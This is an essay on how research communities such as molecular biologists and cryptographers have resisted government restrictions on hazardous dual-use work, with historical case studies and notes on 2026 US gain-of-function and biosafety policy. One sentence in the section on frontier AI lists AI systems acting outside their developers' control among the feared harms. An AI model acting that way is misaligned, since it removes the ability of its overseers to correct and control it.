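# How Research Communities Resist Restrictions on Their Own Hazardous Work

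## How a research community can act as a political constituency

Since the 1970s, governments have tried several times to restrict research that could cause large-scale harm, and the researchers doing it have often opposed them. The disputes have covered recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms), cryptography, experiments that make viruses more dangerous and, most recently, the most powerful AI models. Nearly all of this research is dual-use, meaning its results can be used for both good and harm. Strong encryption, for example, protects both a bank's customers and a spy's messages. Researchers have objected more often to rules that other people write and enforce than to rules as such. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, for instance, molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for their own experiments.

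A research community here means the people who do a particular kind of research, as well as their professional societies, journals and institutions. It can act politically much as farmers or doctors do when a government proposes to change how they work.

### Hazards with and without defenders

Some dangers have no constituency to defend them. In December 2024 astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, and at first gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) cites the episode as a sign that states need to have international agreements ready. Governments may well quarrel over who pays for a deflection mission and who commands it, but nobody loses a job or a grant if the asteroid misses.

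May (1991), in *Reconsidering Policy Design*, placed policies on a continuum from those "with publics", roughly those that organised groups watch and fight over, to those "without publics", which hardly anyone follows. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, put all natural disaster policy at the "without publics" end, where progress depends on technical experts. His main example is American earthquake policy. Seismologists and structural engineers founded professional societies, gained allies such as Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, and kept the subject in front of Congress until it passed a national earthquake act in 1977. The professional community concerned with hurricanes was much smaller, and a comparable federal programme for wind damage came only in 2004. The main obstacle in the earthquake case was public apathy, which May (1991), in *Addressing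 public risks*, took as the normal condition despite general awareness of the danger.

The contrast with research is imperfect. Birkland also records that local boosters denied the danger after the Californian earthquakes of 1906 and 1925, presumably because admitting it would have hurt business. Asteroid defence is also dual-use. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* explains that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could in principle push one towards it. Once a defence technology has its own engineers and budget, some people will have reason to defend it.

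The people who best understand the danger from a line of experiments include those who run the experiments, and any rule will restrict their work. Seismologists, by contrast, press a reluctant government to act against a danger they did not create. A virologist who has spent fifteen years studying how influenza spreads has a laboratory, a salary and several doctoral students depending on the next grant. The same virologist probably also believes that the work will save lives in the next pandemic, and may be right. A politician who proposes a restriction therefore faces informed opposition from people who have a material stake in the work and sincerely believe in it, and outsiders find it hard to tell how much each motive contributes.

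### Constituency power

A constituency is a group that has a stake in a policy and can reward or punish the people who decide it. Constituency power is the group's ability to change or block that policy. Researchers have few votes, and outside the technology industry they have little money to give to campaigns. Their power comes mostly from their knowledge, the trust people place in them, and a claim to liberty that most other trades cannot make.

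Knowledge matters most in the day-to-day running of policy. Guston's *Between Politics and Science* (2000) analyses science policy with principal-agent theory, an economic framework for situations in which one party (the principal) delegates a task it cannot perform to another (the agent). Government is the principal, and scientists, who know far more about the work, are the agents. Government therefore has trouble choosing the right people to fund (adverse selection) and, once it has paid them, telling whether they are doing what it wanted (moral hazard). Guston quotes the geologist John Wesley Powell, who told a congressional commission in 1884 that the law could not directly control scientific operations because researchers had to keep modifying them. Powell was arguing for leaving scientists alone. Guston does not accept that conclusion, but he treats the underlying imbalance of knowledge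 as the central problem of science policy.

Legislators also depend on researchers to judge risk, because most people who can read an experiment's protocol and assess its dangers work in the field or close to it. Even officials who set out to end a line of research rely on the researchers' judgement. Under the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (United States Government, 2026), the scientist who leads a project must first determine whether the proposal falls into a prohibited class and attest to the answer in writing. Funding agencies must then check the attestations, and an independent review body may audit up to a quarter of those stating that a proposal is not in a prohibited class each year.

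Prestige lets researchers appeal directly to the public without going through officials. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that courts and legislative hearings call on scientists to supply the facts on which others then decide, and that scientists had turned this authority into money and influence. Prestige also depends on scientists appearing disinterested. Guston describes how early studies of science policy portrayed scientists as an apolitical elite, until journalists began to portray them as one more interest group. A research community that fights hard over its own funding risks confirming the journalists' view.

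The third asset is academic freedom, the claim of scholars to choose, pursue and publish research without outside control, subject to the standards of their discipline. Its modern American form owes much to the engineer and wartime science administrator Vannevar Bush and the sociologist Robert Merton. *Autonomy Is the Pulsing Heart of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that both men reached their prime in the 1940s, when Germany and the Soviet Union treated scientists as assets of the state. That history gives the claim a moral weight that has little to do with any particular experiment. The claim can also attract allies. A chemical manufacturer who objects to an emissions rule is defending a business, but a scientist who objects to a publication rule can say that everyone's liberty is at stake, and civil-liberties groups with no interest in the science may agree.

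### Boundary work

Researchers often use all three assets at once by arguing about what science is. Gieryn called this boundary work, in which scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to distinguish it from something else and so protect its authority, resources or autonomy. He used three cases to examine how scientists draw this line in public and what they gain from where they draw it. Philosophers had long looked instead for a criterion that separates science from non-science.

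The physicist John Tyndall spent much of his career at the Royal Institution in London, where he lectured to the public and campaigned for support for science. He competed with the churches, which held authority over education and explanations of nature, and with engineers, who took credit for building steam engines and telegraphs with little help from science. Tyndall presented science as useful and based on observable facts when he argued against religion, and as theoretical and pure when he argued against the engineers. In the latter case, he said science needed practical justification no more than Homer's *Iliad* did. Although these descriptions conflicted, Gieryn declined to call Tyndall dishonest, because science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasized whichever side suited the rival he was facing.

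The second case concerns phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, the public regarded George Combe, its leading advocate, as a scientist, and the city's anatomists set out to discredit him. They said that he had religious ambitions, that his theories were too vague to test, and that he appealed to popular opinion where only trained people could judge. Combe replied that the experts had made up their minds in advance, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. The university refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. The anatomists were right about phrenology, but any established group can use the same method, including against a colleague who favours outside regulation.

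The third case is the closest to the disputes over hazardous research. In the early 1980s members of the Reagan administration believed that the Soviet Union was relying partly on American science to build up its military. In August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be presented at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. The papers were unclassified, but the department thought that some had military uses, and Soviet scientists were attending. The following month a panel of the National Academy of Sciences published *Scientific Communication and National Security*, which became known as the Corson Report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University (FAS 2012).

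The panel separated a core of basic university research from its technological applications and argued that this core had contributed very little to Soviet gains, which came mainly through equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade. It also argued that controls on communication would drive scientists away from militarily sensitive subjects and stop colleagues from checking one another's results. It recommended "security by accomplishment" instead, which meant more money and better facilities for science. Gieryn noticed that the panel drew a firm line between basic and applied research when it wanted to keep government out of university laboratories, but blurred that line when it wanted to remind legislators that basic research leads to useful technology.

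This did not make the panel wrong. Gieryn left it to the public and its legislators to debate whether the panel's advice served national security. Evidence could test the claim about how the Soviet Union obtained technology. He also thought it was a mistake to reduce such arguments to illusions that serve professional interests. Boundary work does not always succeed, and by February 1983 the administration had begun reviewing how to control unclassified but militarily sensitive scientific papers.

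The Corson panel blamed harm on people outside the university who misuse the knowledge it produces. That argument works reasonably well for a paper on laser optics, but badly in later disputes over pathogens that could escape from the laboratory, where the research itself is the source of the harm. It is also awkward for an AI company that both does the research and sells the product.

### What a restriction takes from the researcher

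How hard a community fights depends partly on what it stands to lose, and governments have four main ways of restricting research.

The American policy of 2026 is a condition on federal funding, although the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, announced it in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition on such research. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by American entities would need further legislation. For a university laboratory, the difference between a funding condition and a full ban may be slight, because few private sponsors could replace the government. A scientist who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can also lose eligibility for all federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

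Publication limits allow scientists to do an experiment but deny them credit for it. Scientists build careers on being first to report a result, so a finding that nobody may read is worth little to the person who made it. Other researchers cannot test or use it. The blocked papers in San Diego are a mild example, since the authors kept their grants and laboratories.

Licensing systems and export controls require researchers to get permission before doing the work or before sending its products or technical details abroad. Researchers lose control over timing and over their choice of collaborators. A licence that takes a year to arrive may be useless in a fast-moving field. Export controls conflict especially with academic habits because they can treat a conversation with a foreign colleague as an export. Cryptographers opposed these controls by arguing that computer code is a form of speech.

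An outright ban prohibits the work regardless of who funds it. Researchers may then have no lawful use in the country for skills that took a decade to acquire, and they have little left to negotiate except how the ban defines the work it covers.

Researchers may find conditions on federal grants harder to stop than a general ban, even though a ban harms them most. A general ban usually needs a statute, so researchers can lobby against the bill in committee and before votes. A president can attach conditions to grants by executive order, which gives opponents far fewer chances to intervene.

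### Gain-of-function research and frontier AI models

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Read literally, the term covers much ordinary biology, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin. The dispute is over research that could make a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread or evade immunity. Defenders say this work helps them recognise threats early and prepare vaccines and drugs, while critics reply that an accident could start the outbreak the research was meant to prevent. The 2026 policy prohibits "dangerous gain-of-function" research (DGOF), which it defines as work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven listed outcomes, and that could also have significant negative consequences for society. Earlier American rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, whereas this definition can cover any biological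 agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). How much research the policy prohibits therefore depends largely on who judges what counts as "substantial" and "significant".

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually define the category by how much computation a model's training used and how much the training cost. The feared harms include help with building weapons, attacks on computer networks, and systems that act outside their developers' control. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, which makes later restrictions hard to enforce. Companies build most frontier models, so researchers can have shares at stake as well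 as salaries and reputations. The field already overlaps with biology. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House policy on high-risk life sciences does not bar funding for biological research that uses AI, and a new interagency group will monitor developments instead.

### Merits and outcomes

In every dispute of this kind, whether the objection was right on its merits is a separate question from whether it prevailed. Whether a community defeats a rule can depend on whether it has powerful allies, regardless of how sensible the rule is.

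Researchers' stake in a policy does not show whether their objections to it are correct. In response to the 2026 gain-of-function policy, infectious-disease specialists told Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the controversy, reports two other criticisms. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said that the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said that the policy was so uncertain in practice that it could prove too loose or too strict. Lipsitch's criticism is harder to dismiss as professional self-defence because he supports the policy's aim, but it still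 has to be checked against how officials apply the rules. Objections from researchers who could lose grants need the same check and may prove correct.

Researchers who oppose a bill may defeat it, weaken it, delay it, or accept a restriction on condition that they write the details. It is often harder to determine whether the fear behind the bill was justified, even decades later. If the feared accident never happens, the fear may have been exaggerated, or the precautions it prompted may have worked.

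## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1979: biologists write their own rules and defeat federal bills

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to make recombinant DNA and put it into bacteria or viruses. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, researchers feared that this might make a virus more virulent or a bacterium resistant to antibiotics. They were also worried because their standard laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, has relatives that live in the human gut. Nobody had shown that any of this would happen, and both the biologists who raised the alarm and the colleagues who disagreed with them were guessing.

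### From the first letter to the NIH Guidelines

In the summer of 1973, participants at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire asked its chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The letter, which *Science* printed that September, asked the academy to set up a committee on the hazards of recombinant DNA. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed one of his own experiments after colleagues objected to it.

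In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including James Watson, David Baltimore and Stanley Cohen, published a second letter. They asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the experiments that worried them most, chiefly those that might give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance or genes from animal viruses. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

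That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists replaced the moratorium with precautions that grew stricter with the supposed risk of each experiment. They kept the ban on the experiments they thought most dangerous. For others they required "biological containment", which Time's *Doomsday* explained as using strains of *E. coli* so disabled that they would die almost at once outside a test tube.

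The organisers left two large subjects off the agenda: the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of the technique for biological weapons. There was a practical case for this, since a meeting with three days to agree on laboratory rules could hardly have settled either. But the omission is also a good example of boundary work, because it turned the problem into one of keeping organisms inside laboratories, which biologists could claim to handle better than anyone else.

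Nearly everyone at Asilomar was a biologist, apart from a few lawyers and some journalists. LeRoy Walters, a Georgetown bioethicist who later served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, wrote the foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, the NIH director of the time. In it, he conceded that the invitation list was narrow and the meeting semi-private, but thought these were quibbles about an important and constructive event. Senator Edward Kennedy, who held his first hearings two months after the meeting, complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

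NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met immediately after the Asilomar conference and spent the rest of the year turning the conference's principles into rules. Scientists filled nearly all the seats, and DeWitt Stetten of NIH chaired it. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not brought in experts on infection, who knew better how unlikely K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was to become an epidemic pathogen. The narrow membership therefore seems to have led the committee to write rules that were too strict, which a purely self-interested committee would not have done.

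Fredrickson had become director in July 1975 and had barely heard of the enzymes involved. He insisted on a public hearing before he issued anything, and many scientists resented it. In December, Stetten telephoned him to report that the committee had finished, then came back to his colleagues with drooping shoulders and told them the director wanted to hear from the public.

NIH issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, from a basic laboratory for harmless organisms to one with airlocks and protective clothing, and they prohibited some experiments. A scientist who broke the rules risked losing grants but could not be prosecuted. Other federal research agencies soon agreed to apply the Guidelines, but private companies did not have to. Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, objected that the agency paying for most of the research should not also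 regulate it.

### Cambridge

In the summer of 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set out to ban recombinant DNA research in the city, which is home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). After public meetings, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium, later extended by four months, and appointed a board of citizens to study the question. The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines, and the council agreed in February 1977.

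The outcome is evidence against the fear that lay people would shut the field down. But many Harvard professors bitterly resented the delay. Chira reported in "Red Tape and DNA" (*Harvard Crimson*, June 1978) that researchers at the University of California made a discovery in the spring of 1977 that members of a Harvard laboratory believed they could have pursued themselves. George Wald, an emeritus biologist at Harvard, thought the moratorium was useful because it brought the subject to public attention. He also said that some professors agreed with him that the public had a right to check research, but kept quiet while the university lobbied against it.

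### The bills of 1977

Cambridge's example made it likely that other cities would write their own rules, and the Guidelines still did not cover industry. Both were reasons for a federal law. Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas introduced the first of twelve bills in February 1977. On 23 February NIH invited leading scientists to hear selected passages from the proposals, including the heavy penalties, because most of them had paid little attention until then. An angry forum at the National Academy of Sciences two weeks later, where protesters sang in the hall, ended their remaining indifference.

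An interagency committee that Fredrickson's staff had helped to run drew up the Carter administration's bill, which was modest at first. Its main new requirement was that researchers register every project before starting it, whoever funded it. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*, a notice to universities from the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), called this precedent-setting. Kennedy introduced the bill on 1 April 1977 and then rewrote it. His version would have let states and cities set stricter rules than the federal ones and put the field under a national commission, which Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) compares with the bodies that regulated atomic energy.

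In the House, a bill from Representative Paul Rogers of Florida, who chaired the health subcommittee, left regulation with HEW and allowed stricter local rules only where they were necessary to protect health or the environment. Preemption, or how far a federal law should override local ones, caused more trouble than the safety rules did. Burke Zimmerman, a member of the subcommittee's staff, insisted in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, his explanation of the later House bill, that nobody had ever proposed safety standards other than the NIH Guidelines. Congress was thus debating whether to give the biologists' own rules the force of law, and who would enforce them.

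### The lobbying

Many of the scientists who worked hardest against Kennedy's bill had originally raised the alarm. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* reported that new findings had convinced a number of them that the research was safe. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had helped develop the disabled strains of *E. coli*, had been one of the more cautious scientists, but in April 1977 he wrote an open letter to Fredrickson explaining why he no longer thought work with those strains was dangerous. In June the Gordon Conference, where the controversy had started four years earlier, sent Congress a letter against the bill with 137 signatures, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. When Berg was asked on television in March 1977 whether he regretted his warning, he replied that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", as Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*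 recounts.

The opposition organised through the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the field's largest professional society. The society preferred a mild law under HEW, with uniform national standards, to Kennedy's commission, and its president, Harlyn Halvorson, did not campaign against all legislation. Fredrickson thought Halvorson very effective. In New York, Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University and other biologists lobbied Governor Hugh Carey, who vetoed a restrictive bill in the summer of 1977, saying it limited academic freedom.

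After its experience with Cambridge, Harvard wanted a federal law, as long as it overrode the city's rules. Harvard and two other universities formed "Friends of DNA", a group that hired a lobbyist and sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 institutions. When an amendment weakened the preemption clause in the Rogers bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Congressional staff told Chira that Harvard's lobbying was arrogant and aggressive, which the university's administrators denied.

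In 1977, Shing Chang and Stanley Cohen of Stanford found that living bacteria could cut and rejoin DNA from different species. Cohen, who had signed Berg's letter, sent the result to Fredrickson in September, before publication, and argued that researchers were only repeating a natural process. Opponents of legislation took the result to Congress, where it was easy to understand. If bacteria had been exchanging genes this way for millions of years, a law against doing it in a laboratory seemed to serve little purpose.

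The experiment could not support so broad a conclusion. Chang and Cohen had arranged conditions that favoured the exchange, so they showed that it was possible, but not how often it happens outside a laboratory or with which genes. A natural origin also does not make an organism safe, as smallpox shows. It is hard to establish how much the result influenced Congress. Fredrickson does not mention it in his short history of the Guidelines, which attributes the legislators' loss of interest to strong appeals from scientists and their organisations.

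### Why no bill passed

Kennedy postponed action on his bill in September 1977. In the House, according to Xconomy, legislation stalled partly because Rogers was on bad terms with Harley Staggers, who chaired the full committee. Zimmerman wrote that the bills contained so much administrative detail that members buried them in amendments, and that many scientists objected to provisions they had misunderstood. He had helped write the legislation and may have been too quick to blame its critics' grasp of administrative law. Still, his account fits the record, which shows that Congress agreed on the safety standards but not on how to administer them.

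That autumn, researchers' own conduct nearly revived the case for a law. William Rutter's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned the insulin gene using a bacterial carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and began again with another carrier, but did not tell the university's review committee for months. Fredrickson heard about it only when a reporter from *Science* called NIH. No harm followed, but in November Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned everyone concerned at a hearing that Fredrickson found the most hostile he had yet faced. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, argued there that the First Amendment protected research, an argument Fredrickson had already publicly given up. Fredrickson came away convinced that NIH needed a mild federal law within six months or would have to abandon self-regulation.

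He therefore endorsed the last serious attempt, a two-year interim bill from Rogers and Staggers. It would have extended the safety sections of the Guidelines to everyone, allowed inspections, set a civil fine of $5,000 and created a commission to study long-term policy. Staggers once asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a version, but staff members found it full of procedural errors. The bill had cleared the committee by June 1978, but neither chamber passed a bill.

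The biologists' lobbying made a law seem less urgent, and quarrels in Congress then used up the time left to pass one. Lobbying alone probably did not defeat the bills, since Harvard, the White House and the director of NIH all wanted a bill in some form in 1978.

### Looser rules and public members

Meanwhile NIH was revising the Guidelines, which had needed changes within six months of publication but contained no procedure for making them. In September 1977 the RAC published a new text that lowered the precautions for many experiments. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, accused NIH of weakening the rules "without any scientific criteria whatsoever", and the environmental group Friends of the Earth suspected NIH of trying to soften them before Congress could make them law. An NIH spokesman replied that the revision had begun before the current bills existed. Fredrickson's chronology supports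 this, dating the start of the committee's work to January 1977.

Joseph Califano, the Secretary of HEW, had the new text reviewed further before approving it. His general counsel, Peter Libassi, held another public hearing in September 1978 and met with environmentalists, drug companies and university safety committees. Califano then broadened the RAC by adding more members from outside science, and moved the power to appoint members from the NIH director to himself. A former congressman, Ray Thornton, became chairman. Fredrickson had worried that lay members would not follow the technical questions, but he later supported the change because it reduced political conflict.

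The revised Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, gave universities more responsibility for enforcement and included a procedure for further changes. Researchers got looser rules just as the public got a larger part in writing them. Califano also asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers over industry, though Walters describes companies in 1980 submitting their plans to the RAC voluntarily.

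### Did self-governance work?

Walters judges the episode favourably for several reasons. Scientists paused before anyone had been hurt, then relaxed the rules as evidence came in, losing at most two or three years. The RAC met in public and published its papers. Government paid for most of the research, so the threat of losing a grant restrained scientists much as a law would have. In 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tested recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation, NIH penalised him through his funding. According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of such research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen.

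The last fact shows that the danger was small, or at least much smaller than many had feared, but it is weak evidence about whether the rules would have worked against a large one. Some credit also belongs to outsiders. Fredrickson forced the first public hearing on reluctant scientists, Califano changed the committee, and scientists were under the threat of legislation throughout. In 1980 and 1981, with that threat gone, some organisers of Asilomar proposed abolishing the RAC and making the Guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and Thornton relaxed the rules further but kept the committee.

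Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge citizens' board and later on the RAC, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that scientists had reduced a wide range of social questions to laboratory safety, and had relied too much on expert opinion where experiments could have measured the risk. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian of science Susan Wright examined how biologists came to agree that the work was safe, with particular attention to a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Participants there agreed that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. In her account, advocates then presented this narrow finding to Congress as a general assurance of safety, while commercial competition added to the pressure for looser rules.

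Fredrickson's history partly supports Wright. He describes the workshop as a review of evidence on particular bacterial systems, and NIH had to call further meetings on viruses and plant pathogens after critics challenged the proposed precautions. Later experience has supported the Falmouth participants more than those who expected epidemics, but Wright's complaint that Congress heard more certainty than the evidence allowed could be valid even if the optimists were right.

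A later dispute in Germany shows the general argument about professional self-control most clearly. In 2014 the National Academy of Sciences and the country's main research funder proposed that scientific institutions review dual-use research themselves, and they later suggested giving the job to existing research ethics committees. The German Ethics Council wanted legislation and compulsory consultation of a national commission. In *The dual use of research ethics committees*, Salloch (2018) sided largely with the council. She argued that a profession's code governs only its own members, while the people who would misuse research are mostly outsiders. She also argued that society lets professions regulate themselves because of their expertise, but biomedical researchers are not experts on terrorism, have no established link to the security services, and have an interest in seeing research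 go ahead. She would keep self-control for training and advice and add legal oversight for high-risk work.

Salloch confined her argument to deliberate misuse, so it applies only in part to the 1970s, when people mainly feared accidents and biologists could reasonably claim to know how to contain a bacterium. Her point about expertise applies most directly to biological weapons, which the organizers of Asilomar left off the agenda. She describes the same conflict of interest that Chargaff saw at NIH, although the early errors there were on the side of caution.

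### The draft policy of 2026

The Guidelines, revised many times, are still in force. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), dated 19 August, sets out a draft policy to replace them. The draft would extend coverage from recombinant or synthetic genetic material to laboratory research with any biohazard that may endanger human health, including unmodified germs and toxins. It would no longer cover genetically modified plants.

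The draft loosens some rules and tightens others. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of the two texts, one member of a university's biosafety committee could approve certain low-risk experiments alone, which the current rules forbid. Universities would no longer have to report minor accidents to NIH, but they would have to post all incident reports on a public website. Every four years, they would also need NIH to approve a written assurance that they comply.

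Microbiologists have so far cooperated with the process. In *ASM Welcomes NIH Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (September 2025), the American Society for Microbiology offered to host officials so they could hear from its members. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) describes a later meeting that the society requested, where members with biosafety expertise commented before the draft appeared. NIH also ran six regional listening sessions and considered more than two hundred comments, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

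NIH set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for comments on the draft, and its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) schedules the final policy for the autumn. The policy was still a draft in October, and its requirements would begin six months after final publication, so the Guidelines should remain in force into 2027.

Like the Guidelines, the new policy would be a condition of funding. It would cover all relevant research at any institution that takes NIH money, no matter who pays for the project, but it would not cover companies that take none. The 1977 bills would have covered those companies. In 2026, NIH is asking for ideas on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily.

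## Cryptography, 1977–2000: researchers against export controls

Biologists working on recombinant DNA dealt mostly with NIH, which funded their research and wanted it to continue. The academics who began publishing on cryptography in the same years faced the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the American government's own. Good codes in public hands made the agency's foreign intelligence work harder. By 2000 the researchers had won most of what they wanted, with support from large software companies in the last several years.

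### Why the government treated codes as weapons

Cryptography scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, its main users were governments and armies, and the United States put codes with military uses on its munitions list, along with tanks and body armour. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, anyone sending such codes abroad needed a licence. The controls covered information as well as equipment. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials applied them even to research presented at open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners could attend.

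*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to the Corson Report, describes the government's fears about published cryptography research. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA could not break, or learn from published papers how weak their existing codes were. The papers might also expose weaknesses in American codes. Governments keep cipher machines for decades, so a single paper could do lasting damage. Some American equipment still in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems to last until 2030.

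Wallerstein also noted that too much secrecy about codes could itself harm national security. Businesses were starting to move money and records by computer, and without strong encryption they were exposed to fraud and foreign sabotage.

### Publication and prior review, 1977–1982

Older codes required two people to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap. The two parties openly choose a large prime number *p* and a base *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g*^*a* is divided by *p*, and the other does the same with a secret number *b*. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of *g*^(*ab*) divided by *p*, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper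 sees everything they send but has no known practical way to work out *a* or *b* if *p* is large and well chosen.

According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford's magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014), the agency regarded this technique as classified but acknowledged that the two men had used no secret material.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, to warn that the institute and its authors might be breaking the arms export rules. Hellman and two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present new work at an IEEE symposium that October. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the agency's new director, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted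 on his own.

Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics he should avoid, and its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer now advised him that publication was legal, but warned that if a court disagreed, the university could not go to jail for him. The lawyer also thought a long trial would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor. Hellman therefore presented his students' papers while the students stood on the stage, and the government took no action.

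Officials had clearer legal powers over patents. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, to keep his new encryption device secret. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described it to anyone except federal agents. The order gave no reasons and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year.

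Inman first sought a law restricting cryptographic research, modelled on the one for atomic secrets. According to the NSA's history, his bill had no chance because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon limits on trade and the Carter administration was wary of anything that affected academic freedom. The agency also tried to influence grants. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that publishing work proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two inventors of the widely used RSA cipher, would harm national security, and suggested discussing NSA funding instead. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared the agency's demands with the NIH rules on recombinant DNA and wrote that mathematicians had not faced such restraint before. NSF funded both men anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to submit any results that might need classification and wait up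 to 60 days for a decision.

The Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education set up in 1980 with NSF money, produced the compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had not been able to judge how much secrecy was needed; none of them had sought a security clearance. Instead, they proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency could ask for changes, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee, but neither authors nor publishers had to comply.

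Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge useful for real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were needed. Compulsory review never came, but his suspicion was reasonable. According to Wallerstein, the NSA disliked the arrangement because a "blockbuster" paper might reach journal reviewers before its own staff had stopped it.

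By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. Those figures cover only the papers that authors chose to send. Wallerstein also doubted that the scheme would suit other sciences. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and a government agency could understand their papers. Inman recalled that the system ran for about a decade and collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

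The NSA did better where it did not need researchers' cooperation. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other businesses adopted widely. The NSA wanted to shorten the cipher's key from 64 bits to 48, and it and IBM settled on 56. Diffie and Hellman campaigned publicly for a stronger standard and lost. In 1979 Inman called the accusation that the NSA had tampered with the standard totally false. Corrigan-Gibbs considers that statement misleading at best, based on documents declassified since.

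### Fundamental research and NSDD-189

Conflicts like these helped bring about the Corson panel of 1982, which wanted most university research left open but accepted limited controls in a few grey areas. President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Results of such research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security required secrecy, the government had to classify the work.

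University scientists have relied on the directive ever since, but it did little for cryptographers who wrote software, because it allowed restrictions under existing statutes, including the arms export law. When the Commerce Department later took over most encryption controls, its rules generally exempted the results of fundamental research, but not encryption software.

### Clipper and the National Research Council

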